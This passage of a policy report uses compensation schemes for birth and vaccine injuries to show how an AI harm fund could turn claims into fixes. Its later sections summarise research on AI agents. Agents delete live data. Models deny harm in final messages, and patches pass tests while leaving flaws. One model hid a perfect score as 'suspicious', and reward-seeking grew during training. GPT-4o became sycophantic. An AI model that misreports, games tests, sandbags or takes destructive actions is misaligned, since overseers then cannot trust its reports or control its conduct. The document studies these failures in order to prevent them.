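| All specialties | 1,120 | 955 | 821 | 751 | 821 |
| Share from obstetrics and gynaecology | 14% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The scheme can't have caused the first part of this fall, because it opened in 2009. Between 2006 and 2008 obstetric and gynaecological cases fell by 39%, compared with 11% for all other specialties. The scheme probably had little effect on the cases that ended in 2009 and 2010 either, because most of them would have begun before any family received a payment. Imperial College London's *No-fault maternity compensation schemes* (2023) says that such cases could take two to three years.

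The scheme may still have kept the number of lawsuits falling. Japan's Supreme Court suggested in 2013 that the scheme had probably had some effect on the number of medical lawsuits. But the court's figures cover all obstetric and gynaecological cases, and nobody seems to have published how many of those before 2009 concerned cerebral palsy.

The evidence is better on the doctors' fear that investigations would provoke lawsuits. Iwashita counts 63 of 1,501 eligible families (4.2%) who sought damages, 34 of them in court. Among 796 cases with a finished report, only 20 families sought damages after receiving it. Some of the others still had time to sue, so the final figures will be higher. But if the reports had given most parents a reason to go to court, many more would probably have done so by then.

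### Did births become safer?

Ushiro says eligible cases fell rapidly in the first years and believes better care during delivery was the reason. Children born from 2009 to 2013 provide the fairest test, because the same eligibility rules applied to all of them and the deadline for claims has passed. The table compares them with the number of births in Japan.

| Year of birth | Paid cases | Births in Japan | Paid cases per 10,000 births |
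|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 419 | 1,070,000 | 3.9 |
| 2010 | 382 | 1,071,000 | 3.6 |
| 2011 | 355 | 1,051,000 | 3.4 |
| 2012 | 361 | 1,037,000 | 3.5 |
| 2013 | 351 | 1,030,000 | 3.4 |

Paid cases fell by 68, or 16%. If the 2009 rate had continued, the drop in births alone would have reduced them by about 16 cases, roughly a quarter of the change. Chance could explain some of the rest, since a yearly count of this size typically varies by about 20.

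The timing is a bigger problem for Ushiro's explanation. Nearly all of the fall in the rate happened by 2011, the year of the first prevention report. The second report, in May 2012, drew on only 79 cases. The lessons in these reports can hardly have protected babies born before the reports were published. Doctors and midwives may have become more careful as soon as they knew that outsiders would examine any serious injury, but the figures aren't enough to confirm this.

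Other changes in medicine could also have reduced cerebral palsy in Japan. Training in newborn resuscitation was spreading there around this time, and international guidelines from 2010 recommended cooling babies who had been badly short of oxygen, which reduces the risk of disability. Cerebral palsy has also become less common in South Korea, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Declining incidence of cerebral palsy in South Korea*, so rates can fall without Japan's system of investigations.

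Later figures can't settle the question. The council relaxed the limits on birth weight and length of pregnancy in 2015 and again in 2022, so more babies now qualify. Counts for recent birth years are also too low until the five-year deadline passes. By July 2016 the scheme had approved 247 children born in 2012, but it eventually approved 361. Ushiro acknowledges that the current decline follows the falling birth rate.

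Changes in hospital practice are more useful evidence than the number of injuries. Ushiro cites a comparison of earlier and later investigations, in which the later ones contained fewer criticisms of fetal heart monitoring, doses of labour-inducing drugs and newborn resuscitation. The results for suction deliveries are less encouraging. The share of cases in which staff kept to the limit of five pulls fell from 81% in 2009 to 59% in 2011, rose to 82% in 2012 and has since stayed between 70% and 80%.

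The council warns that its data cannot support firm epidemiological conclusions. They include only births that ended in severe cerebral palsy, so a practice that appears in many files may be just as common in births that went well. *Relevant Obstetric Factors for Cerebral Palsy* (Hasegawa, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by comparing the scheme's cases with births in a national database. An AI fund would need a similar comparison with conversations that did no harm.

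On balance, the scheme has probably improved some hospital practices. The evidence that it has prevented many cases of cerebral palsy is weak.

### Were the investigations free of blame?

*A Review of Cause Analysis Reports of the Japan Obstetric Compensation System* (Yoshino, Oka and Kiuchi, 2018) checked the investigations against draft World Health Organization guidelines, which say that systems for reporting medical harm should be confidential and should not punish anyone. It found problems on both counts.

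Yoshino and colleagues examined 442 reports and found that 330 (75%) contained wording that indicated a low standard of care. In 53 reports, comments on the decision to perform a caesarean suggested that the harm might have been avoidable, which they thought a lawyer could use to establish liability. The investigators had agreed in 2009 to keep such judgements out of the reports. Panels also differed in how they assessed the same procedure, pushing a slipped umbilical cord back into place.

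The summaries on the council's website left out hospitals' names, but Yoshino and colleagues could still identify hospitals by comparing the summaries with published court decisions. Removing names would protect an AI developer even less, since a transcript may reveal which assistant wrote it and only a few companies make the most widely used models.

The criticism about blame is harder to act on. Investigators can't help a hospital improve poor care if they never say that it was poor, and some parents joined the scheme to find out whether it was. Few lawsuits followed the reports, which also suggests that the blunt wording did less legal damage than doctors feared. Inconsistent judgements seem the more serious fault, because a hospital has little reason to change its practice if another panel might have approved of it.

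### Shoulder injuries after vaccination

Doctors at the American vaccine compensation programme learned from its claims about a harm that few doctors had described. In 2010 they published the cases of 13 claimants who had severe shoulder pain and restricted movement for more than six months after an injection. Scans and surgery showed damage inside the shoulder. They concluded that the needle had probably gone in too high or too deep, so the vaccine entered the tissues around the joint instead of the muscle. People who give vaccines can learn to avoid this error.

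In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, accepted that an injection could cause one form of shoulder injury, inflammation of a fluid-filled sac. In 2015 the health department proposed adding shoulder injuries to the injury table, and it added them in 2017.

By then shoulder injuries made up about two fifths of all claims. Hesse and colleagues studied 476 shoulder claims that the programme's medical staff had recommended accepting. Two of these dated from 2011 and 227 from 2016. Americans received broadly similar numbers of flu vaccines over those years, so injuries can't have increased a hundredfold. More likely, patients, doctors and lawyers had learned that the programme would pay. Lawyers also had little to lose, since the programme usually pays them even when a claim fails.

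Some of those payments probably went to people whose pain had another cause. Shoulder problems account for about 1% of visits to primary care doctors in the United States, and scans of middle-aged people often show damage whether or not they have had a vaccine. Hesse and colleagues consider it possible, "if not probable", that the programme accepted coincidental injuries. They also point out that people seeking compensation have a reason not to report recovery.

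In *Risk of Shoulder Injury Related to Vaccine Administration*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this risk without relying on claims. They searched the records of a large Californian health system for adults vaccinated between August 2023 and April 2024. They counted an injury only if it affected the vaccinated arm, began within seven days, lasted more than 30 days and had no other identifiable cause. The risk was 1.15 per 10,000 flu vaccinations and 1.84 per 10,000 COVID-19 vaccinations.

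Researchers used diagnosis codes for shoulder problems to identify 32,484 possible cases of injury from vaccination, but confirmed only 265, fewer than 1%. A fund that paid for every shoulder problem in the six months after a vaccination would therefore pay mostly for problems the vaccination didn't cause. The vaccine table covers shoulder pain only if it begins within 48 hours.

The same study suggests that the claims also missed many real injuries. At a rate of 1.15 injuries per 10,000 doses, the roughly 150 million doses of flu vaccine distributed each year would cause about 17,000 injuries, or 75 times the 227 accepted claims from 2016. Many of these injuries would not meet the programme's six-month rule. Even so, the number of claims was a poor guide to the number of injuries, which it could overstate or understate.

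After adjusting for differences between the patients, Zheng and colleagues also found that the risk of injury was 63% higher with COVID-19 vaccines than with flu vaccines. Claims alone could not have shown this difference. Staff injected both vaccines into the same muscle, so the body's inflammatory response to the vaccine may contribute to the injury alongside poor technique. The programme's doctors had raised this possibility but could not test it.

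The programme was also badly placed to prevent the injuries it had discovered, because the manufacturers that finance it don't give the injections. Of the 476 claimants, 168 had their injection in a pharmacy or shop and 147 in a doctor's office. None of those businesses pays more when its staff inject too high. In more than half the cases, the records didn't show whether a nurse, a pharmacist or somebody else had given the vaccine, which made it harder to tell who needed training.

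In July 2020 the health department proposed removing shoulder injuries from the table. It argued that Congress had never meant the programme to cover these injuries, because they result from poor injection technique and not from the vaccine. It also argued that the many claims for them were using up resources meant for other injuries. The department issued a final rule in January 2021, but the new administration delayed it and then withdrew it that April.

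Accepting the argument about technique would have brought fault back into a no-fault scheme. Patients would have had to show how the injection went wrong, and might have had to sue the pharmacist. The complaint about the number of claims was more reasonable, but tighter medical criteria would have addressed it better. If the department had removed the injury, fewer people would have filed claims, and the programme would have lost much of its information about a harm that vaccinators can prevent.

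### The Nordic countries and New Zealand

Sweden introduced no-fault insurance for patients in 1975, and Finland, Norway and Denmark followed over the next two decades. In Sweden and Denmark, assessors often ask whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. This test makes claims harder to win than in Japan, but it means many accepted claims already show something the hospital could have done differently. Other authorities handle complaints and discipline, so a doctor can help a patient file a claim without admitting misconduct.

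Sweden's main patient insurer, Löf, belongs to the regional governments that run the hospitals. It uses the claims it receives to choose safety projects, which it carries out with the medical professions. In its childbirth project, maternity units assessed their own practices and then received visits from colleagues at other hospitals. It's hard to say how many injuries this prevented, because maternity care was improving for other reasons too.

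New Zealand's accident scheme once paid for many medical injuries only if its administrators found that a health professional had made an error. A 2005 reform removed that test, which gave doctors less reason to avoid helping with claims. The administrators must warn the authorities when they believe a claim points to a risk to the public.

Its records helped to show the extent of the problems with surgical mesh, a netting that surgeons implant to support weakened tissue and that has left some patients in severe pain. The scheme had been receiving mesh claims for years, but it published an analysis of them only after patients had organised a campaign and petitioned Parliament. The analysis, published in 2015, covered nine years of claims. Regulators restricted some uses of mesh from late 2017, and the health ministry paused its use for stress incontinence in 2023.

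### Florida's birth-injury programme

Florida has paid for certain severe brain and spinal injuries at birth since 1989. As in Japan, doctors and hospitals finance the programme through fixed charges, it covers a narrow group of badly injured babies, and legislators created it because they feared that malpractice insurance costs would drive doctors out of obstetrics. But families whose children qualify give up nearly all rights to sue, and nobody routinely explains to them what went wrong.

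Florida law requires state regulators to review each claim for possible misconduct. They decide whether to discipline a doctor or hospital, which is a narrower question than why the injury happened. A tired team, a confusing monitor or a missing form may cause an injury without giving regulators anyone to discipline. Florida also has no counterpart to Japan's yearly reports, so hospitals there are unlikely to learn from birth injuries at other hospitals.

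The programme had money for this work. In 2021 the Miami Herald and ProPublica reported that it had built up assets of nearly $1.5 billion while some parents struggled to get it to pay for their children's care. The legislature then raised the payment to parents from $100,000 to $250,000 and gave families a place on the board. Those changes addressed the complaints about compensation but did not create a system for investigating causes.

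### What the schemes that learned did differently

Whether a scheme learns from its claims seems to depend less on the right to sue than on whether somebody has the job of looking for causes. New Zealand bars nearly all lawsuits for compensation and has still learned from its claims. In Japan, families can sue, and hospitals cooperate with the investigations anyway.

| Scheme | Who looks for causes | Who receives the findings | Can the patient or family still sue? |
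|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Expert panels, in every paid case | The family, the hospital, other maternity units and the public | Yes |
| US vaccine programme | Programme doctors, when they notice a pattern | Doctors and health officials | Within limits |
| Sweden | The insurer and the medical professions | Hospitals | Yes |
| New Zealand | The scheme's staff, in selected reviews | Hospitals, regulators and the public | Almost never |
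| Florida | Regulators looking for misconduct | Disciplinary authorities | Rarely |

It also helps if the investigators can't punish anyone, as with NASA's reports from pilots. According to an account of the Japanese scheme quoted by Imperial College London, the government could not have run the scheme because the government can punish doctors. A consumer protection agency running an AI fund would find it harder to get the same cooperation from developers.

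Findings have little effect unless they reach the people who do the work. Japan sends its recommendations to every maternity unit in the scheme. The American programme described shoulder injuries in a medical journal but had no direct way to reach the pharmacies where many of them happened. Even in Japan, a 2021 survey found that many head nurses didn't know about the prevention reports, and the council has since made a particular effort to reach nurses and midwives.

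Japan's approach would be too expensive to use for every claim on a large AI fund. The time of fourteen specialists is justified for a child who will need lifelong care, but not for a $31 grocery order. An AI fund could investigate every death and serious injury, plus a random sample of smaller claims, and monitor the rest for patterns. The sample should include some rejected claims. Japan learns much less from the quarter or so of applications it rejects, because it investigates only the cases it pays for.

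Japan's timetable would also be too slow for AI. A family can apply up to the child's fifth birthday, and the investigation begins only after the council accepts the claim. Hospitals can still use a lesson about suction deliveries years later, but by then an AI developer may no longer offer the model that failed.

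## Turning a claim into a change in an AI system

Suppose a café owner in Seattle asks an AI agent to pay a Danish supplier's invoice for 4,800 kroner, about $700. The agent sends $4,800 instead, and the supplier goes bankrupt before it can return the extra $4,100. The owner never approved a payment of that size, so the fund treats it as unauthorised and reimburses her. The fund can settle the claim using her bank record and the agent's log, but the developer still has to find out why the agent mixed up the currencies.

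### Saving the evidence

The developer should save its records on the day she files, because the agent may soon run on a different model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, if the owner takes 60 days to report the payment and the fund takes another 90 to decide, the model could change twice before anyone investigates.

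Besides the interaction log, the developer needs to keep the exact model version, the developer's and deployer's instructions to the model, the invoice as the agent received it, and the agent's spending permissions. Existing reporting systems rarely collect this much. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the details to an open text box.

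The developer also needs a working copy of the old model to test how often it would repeat the behavior, because the log only records what the model did once.

### Reproducing the failure and finding the cause

AI models can respond differently to the same request, so one rerun proves little. The developer should run the café owner's task many times, along with a control that differs only in the suspected cause, such as the same invoice in dollars. Suppose the agent overpays in 6 of 30 runs with kroner and in none of 30 with dollars. If the currency made no difference, all six failures would occur in the kroner runs only about 1% of the time.

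*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) does this for publicly reported failures of AI agents. In one, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database. The researchers rebuilt the task offline with invented data and added a control in which the software's tests used a temporary database. The models they tested wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

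They built 108 such reconstructions from 253 reports. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused it in 12% of runs on the 63 reconstructions where a comparison was possible.

In 51 of the reconstructions, none of the five models caused the harm. Older or weaker models did cause it in 23 of those without changes to the reconstruction, which suggests that newer models no longer make those mistakes. Another 16 reproduced the harm only after the researchers adjusted them, for example by giving the agent more time or restoring a detail of the product that the report had left out. The last 12 never reproduced it, mostly because the reports included too little about what happened before the harmful step.

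Failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence against a claim. Even if the agent paid correctly in all 30 runs, its true error rate could be as high as about 11%. The fund should pay the café owner based on her bank record and log, whatever the reruns show.

To find the cause, the developer can change one thing at a time and see whether the failure stops. This is more reliable than the agent's own explanation. In the reconstructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of its final message or denied it in 77 of 136 harmful runs. Wang and colleagues went back to the first harmful step in 208 runs and tried changes such as adding a warning or removing time pressure. At least one change halved the harm in 118 of them. In 42 others, the model kept taking the harmful step even after a warning immediately before it.

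Next, the developer should search its logs for every task in which the invoice and the account used different currencies, including those that went well. Searching only for "kroner" would be too narrow, because the agent may make the same mistake with yen or pesos. Searching only for completed payments would miss an agent like the one in Yao's Davos case, which committed its user to a payment without making one. The broader search would also find customers who lost money but never claimed, and the fund could then contact them.

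### Choosing a repair

The developer has at least five ways to respond, and each can fail.

| Repair | What it would do for the café owner | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Teach the model to check currencies, using many example invoices | The model learns the examples but not the general rule, or gets worse at something else |
| Output filter | Block any payment whose currency doesn't match the invoice | The filter misreads a scanned invoice, or blocks correct payments |
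| Change to instructions | Tell the model to check the currency before paying | The model doesn't follow the instruction |
| Limit on permissions | Require her approval above $1,000 | Smaller errors get through, or she approves without reading |
| Withdrawal | Turn off payments, or return to an older model | Users lose a useful service, and the older model may have other faults |

Changing the instructions is the quickest repair but often a weak one. Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant rule in the user's message for the tasks that the models they tested most often got wrong, and the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs. A warning worked better when it appeared after each tool's output and included both the danger and its consequence. With that warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, though the rate for other models was as high as 62%. For the café owner's agent,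 the warning might be that the invoice is in kroner and that sending $4,800 would overpay the supplier by about $4,100.

Across the five models, harm occurred in under 4% of runs protected by controls outside the model, such as spending caps and restricted permissions, compared with about 13% of runs protected by instructions or labels. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of defence faced different tasks. When attackers adapted to the outside controls, the rate of harm rose to about 28%. An attacker could similarly learn to keep each payment just below a spending cap.

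When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of the 135 runs caused harm. But with confirmation required, one model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The simulated user also approved only what the task had asked for, while a busy café owner who sees "Pay 4,800?" may well press yes without checking.

Developers can also turn incidents into filters automatically. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an agent's failure, tries to undo the damage and writes a rule to block similar actions. Some damage can't be undone, such as a deleted file or a payment to a bankrupt supplier, and in those cases the rule protects only later users.

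For this claim, the best response is probably to immediately require approval for large payments, with the currency and dollar amount clearly displayed, and then train the model on a wide range of invoices. This requirement would protect users while the developer finds out whether the training worked.

### Testing the repair

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that turns a recorded failure into a regression test, which checks that the failure hasn't returned. The software saves the inputs and outputs of each call an agent makes to a model or a tool. A developer can then replay the model's bad decision to make a payment and see whether new payment code stops it.

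They tried this on six failures, including an invoice paid in the wrong currency. Every test failed with the faulty code and passed with the repaired code. Because they wrote the tests and repairs together and used simulated models, the results show that the method can work but don't establish how often it would work in practice.

Each recording also tests only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired code to see which the tests would detect. The tests caught every change that let the recorded bad action through, but no test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of the other changes. For example, a test based on the café owner's invoice could pass even if the repair failed for yen.

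Testing a retrained model also requires many fresh runs, because replaying an old decision can't show whether the new model decides differently. If the agent handles 300 varied foreign invoices without an error, its true error rate on such invoices is probably below 1%. Thirty clean runs would be far too few to show this.

A repair can also pass a test without removing the cause. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six serious software flaws. The models often added code that passed the tests but left the flaw in place, and sometimes they changed how the software behaved. The fund or an auditor should therefore keep some test invoices that the developer never sees.

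Once the repair passes the test, the developer can release it to a small share of users first and watch for new errors. The developer should keep the test and run it on every later model. Such testing is cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running a new model through their whole set of reconstructions at $0.54 to $47.

### Claims as tests and claims as rewards

A developer can also use claims to train the model directly. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If each claim lowered the score, the model would learn to do whatever leads to fewer claims. With a test, the developer only checks the finished model and holds back the release if the model fails.

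Claims are safer to use as tests than as rewards in training because they measure harm imperfectly. A claim shows that someone noticed a loss, connected it to the AI system and bothered to file. An agent that makes payments could reduce claims by paying the right amounts, but also by describing payments so vaguely that users don't notice the wrong ones. A bad reward changes how the model behaves with everyone who uses it, while a bad test may let a faulty model through or delay a good one.

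OpenAI had this kind of trouble with user feedback in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

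OpenAI's tests before launch looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release finished on 25 April. Two days later, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch checks.

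Claims are better evidence than thumbs-up ratings because the claimant has to prove an injury. But someone who quits a job after a chatbot praises the idea may never blame the chatbot. Because people often like being flattered, claims could miss the harm from flattery, much as the ratings did.

### Would training reduce harm or only complaints?

A model trained on a score may learn to pursue a high score instead of what its developers wanted. This is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that pursues the score and one that pursues the developers' goal act the same way whenever the scoring is accurate. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

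The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, but that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

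| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what the grader appeared to want. The trend was weaker on some other tasks, and models with safety training may behave differently. The experiment did not involve compensation claims, but it shows that more reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to whoever scores it.

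Højmark and colleagues argue that punishing such a model for bad behaviour may only teach it what graders punish in particular settings. They cite an Anthropic report of a model that got hold of a test's answers without permission and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A payment agent trained to avoid claims could similarly learn to hide its errors.

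Training against claims would probably reduce harms that victims almost always notice, such as a missing $4,100. For harms they often miss, it might reduce claims without reducing the harms. The developer can lower this risk by scoring the outcome, such as whether the payment matched the invoice, rather than whether anyone filed a claim. An auditor should also check a random sample of payments. If claims fall from 100 a month to 40 but the auditor still finds 5 wrong payments in every 10,000, the agent is no safer.

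### Why claims must be divided by use

The number of claims says little about how dangerous a product is unless the fund knows how much people use it. Suppose two payment agents have these records over a year:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 50 |
| Payments made | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Claims per million payments | 20 | 100 |

Agent A has four times as many claims as Agent B, but Agent B has five times as many claims per payment it makes. A fund that ranked products by number of claims would investigate the wrong one first. Real products often differ much more in scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a harm that affected one in a million users each week would hurt 500 people a week.

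Dividing claims by use still isn't enough if some victims are more likely to claim than others. Suppose Agent A's app never mentions the fund and only 5% of its victims claim, while Agent B's app has a prominent link to the fund and half of its victims claim. Agent A has then harmed people in 4,000 payments, or 400 per million, and Agent B in 100 payments, or 200 per million. Agent A is twice as dangerous per payment, but Agent B looks worse because its app tells victims about the fund.

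*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of reports with its share of all users, and works out how far differences in reporting could distort that comparison. If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a harm, then its harm rate is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

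The same method works for products. Agent B made about 5% of the payments but accounted for 20% of the claims, 4.2 times its share of payments. The fund can conclude that Agent B is more dangerous than average only if it is confident that Agent B's victims are less than 4.2 times as likely to claim as the average victim. In the example they are about eight times as likely, so the conclusion would be wrong. The fund can use audits or a second record of harms to estimate how likely victims are to claim, but it can't estimate this from the claims alone.

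### Other ways claims can mislead

The source of reports also affects which failures developers fix. Among the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on AI products, and 88 of these involved an attacker. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker. A developer that learned only from researchers' demonstrations would concentrate on attacks and might neglect ordinary mistakes like the café owner's payment. Claims would help correct this because they come from people who have lost something.

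But claims would have their own bias towards losses that are large and easy to prove. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar bias in their catalogue of 487 events. Of the 336 in which a generative AI agent took the action, 24% involved actual harm, but they say this figure reflects how they collected the cases, not how risky agents are.

Some claims may also be false. A competitor could file 30 invented claims against Agent B, which would raise its claim rate from 100 to 160 per million payments. Requiring bank records and the agent's logs would stop most of these, but a determined competitor could set up a real account and send the agent a deliberately confusing invoice. If the developer uses claims as tests, a planted claim mostly wastes its engineers' time and may expose a real weakness. If the developer uses claims as rewards, the person planting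 them gains some control over how the model behaves.

Because claims arrive late, the fund should count each one against the model version that caused the harm. Otherwise, claims about older versions would make a safe new model look dangerous in its first months, and problems with a dangerous new model would not show up until its victims began to claim.

### Sharing the failure without the customer's data

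The café owner's log contains her bank details and her supplier's. Chawla and Koul recommend removing sensitive information before saving a recording, and the developer could replace the names and account numbers but keep the currencies and amounts. Removing sensitive information is much harder when a chatbot has encouraged self-harm, because the most private parts of the conversation are also the evidence. The fund could keep the original under strict access rules and have someone invent a conversation that triggers the same failure. Before relying on the invented version, the developer should check that the model fails about as often with it as with the original.

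An invented example also protects most trade secrets, because it shows other developers the failure without revealing the model's weights or its full instructions. If those instructions caused the failure, the fund's investigators could read them in confidence and publish a general description.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports of flaws to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models too. A person who finds such a flaw may have to fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues built a tool that sends one standard report to whichever developers, databases and security agencies the person chooses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a centre where organisations subscribe to reports about particular models or kinds of harm.

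A compensation fund could run such a service fairly easily, because it receives claims about every firm and competes with none of them. The service would be in addition to any report the law requires. The fund should tell developers about a flaw before it tells the public, because criminals could send misleading invoices to agents that still have the flaw. Software security researchers commonly give the maker time to repair a flaw before they publish it.

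Regulators could also turn one firm's failure into a test for the whole industry. In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) proposed that the US road safety regulator use driverless cars' data and driving simulators to reconstruct each crash and update its safety standards. A financial regulator could likewise require every payment agent to pass a set of tests on foreign invoices. The regulator would have to keep changing the invoices, or developers would train their agents to pass those specific tests.

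### When reports outrun repairs

Finding failures faster doesn't help if nobody has time to repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find security flaws in widely used software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports the security firm VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. By 2 November, the ledger listed 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report 193.

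The number of repairs is probably higher than 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic separately counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. That is still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported. Some of the rest were reported recently, and repairs take time.

Checking the reports is slow too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. It now sends some reports unchecked to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of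 34 such reports because they didn't describe real security flaws. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so it has some interest in criticising the project, but Anthropic also describes human review as the bottleneck.

An AI developer could fall behind in the same way. If it received 100 claims a week and could investigate 20, more than 4,000 would be waiting after a year. Grouping claims by cause would help a great deal, since one repair might address hundreds of claims about payments made in the wrong currency. The developer could then start with the failures that do the most harm per use of the product.

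Many software maintainers are volunteers repairing flaws that someone else found. An AI developer earns money from the product that failed, so the fund can reasonably expect it to hire more investigators. The fund could set a deadline for repairing each confirmed failure and charge the developer the full cost of any later claim with the same cause. If the agent overpaid another Danish supplier after the deadline, the developer would pay the whole $4,100.

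## When one failure is too large to pay for or learn from

The developer in the café example can trace a $4,100 overpayment and repair the agent, and the fund can easily cover the loss. This works only if the first failure is small. If it costs billions of dollars or kills thousands of people, the fund may be unable to pay, and the lesson may come too late to be of use.

### Four breaking points

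A fund can run out of money. The US vaccine trust fund held $4.66 billion on 30 September 2025, according to KFF. Congress lets the programme pay claims only from that fund, as the law lecturer Peter Grossi points out in *Adding Autism Claims to the VICP Would Likely Destroy It* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review. In a second article there, *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026), he estimates the cost of covering profound autism, which no credible evidence links to vaccines. Past diagnoses would cost almost $100 billion under the usual time limit, or $250 billion if the court lets people claim for the previous eight years. Paying 5% of the smaller sum or 2% of the larger would take about $5 billion, more than the fund held.

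An empty fund would also struggle to pay ordinary claims, because it would no longer earn interest on its reserve. On KFF's figures, the vaccine fund would have fallen $120 million short in fiscal 2025 without its interest income.

AI claims could empty a fund faster because many users depend on the same model. Suppose a million people use a payment agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $4,100. If the losses are independent, the fund will pay about 10,000 claims a year, or $41 million, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than $1 million. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a single fault that causes every user to lose $4,100. The average cost is still $41 million a year, but the fund pays nothing in most years and owes $4.1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

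A firm may become judgment-proof long before a fund runs out, with no financial reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this affects the care a firm takes. If precautions cost x, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the loss is L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L. A firm with assets of y, less than L, can lose only y. If it has no insurance and cares only about its average costs, it minimises x + p(x) × y instead.

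The table applies this to an accident that would cost $5 billion. The last three columns add the cost of the precautions to the average cost of the accident.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Society's total | Total for a firm with $1bn | Total for a firm with $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $150m | $30m | **$3m** |
| Basic tests | $10m | 1% | $60m | **$20m** | $11m |
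| Tests and strict containment | $40m | 0.2% | **$50m** | $42m | $40.2m |

Society would want strict containment. The firm with $1 billion stops at basic tests, and the firm with $100 million does nothing.

Shavell also found that negligence law handles this problem somewhat better than strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, a firm under strict liability has a financial reason to pay for containment only if its assets exceed $3.75 billion. Under negligence, the threshold falls to $3 billion if a court treats containment as reasonable care. A fund that bills firms for harm regardless of fault loses this advantage.

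As with a voluntary fund, firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, and 70% of the premium pays for losses that this person would never have had to bear. Trout adds that the prospect of a government bailout similarly gives firms less reason to take care, because it too limits what they can lose.

Some harms would leave nobody to compensate. Payment for a death normally goes to the victim's family, which helps only if the family survives. A fund also needs working banks, hospitals and courts. Tran writes that no single state has the capacity to remedy potentially catastrophic AI harms, such as a military system that starts or escalates a war.

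The last breaking point is a failure that rules out a second attempt. Human extinction is the clearest case, but a failure can be irreversible even if nearly everyone survives. If a dangerous model's weights spread to thousands of private computers, its developer may learn exactly what went wrong and still be unable to withdraw the model.

### What it costs to learn from experience

If a pattern becomes visible after k failures that each cost L, learning about it costs k × L. Doctors at the American vaccine programme first described shoulder injuries from 13 cases. At $200,000 each, those cases would have cost $2.6 million, which the trust fund could easily afford. At $5 billion each, 13 failures would cost $65 billion, and the first alone would cost more than the trust fund holds.

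Dividing $4.66 billion by k = 13 gives about $358 million, the largest loss per failure at which a fund can still afford to learn. This is one way to estimate the catastrophic threshold, the size of loss above which a fund cannot pay for a single failure, or society cannot allow even one for the sake of learning.

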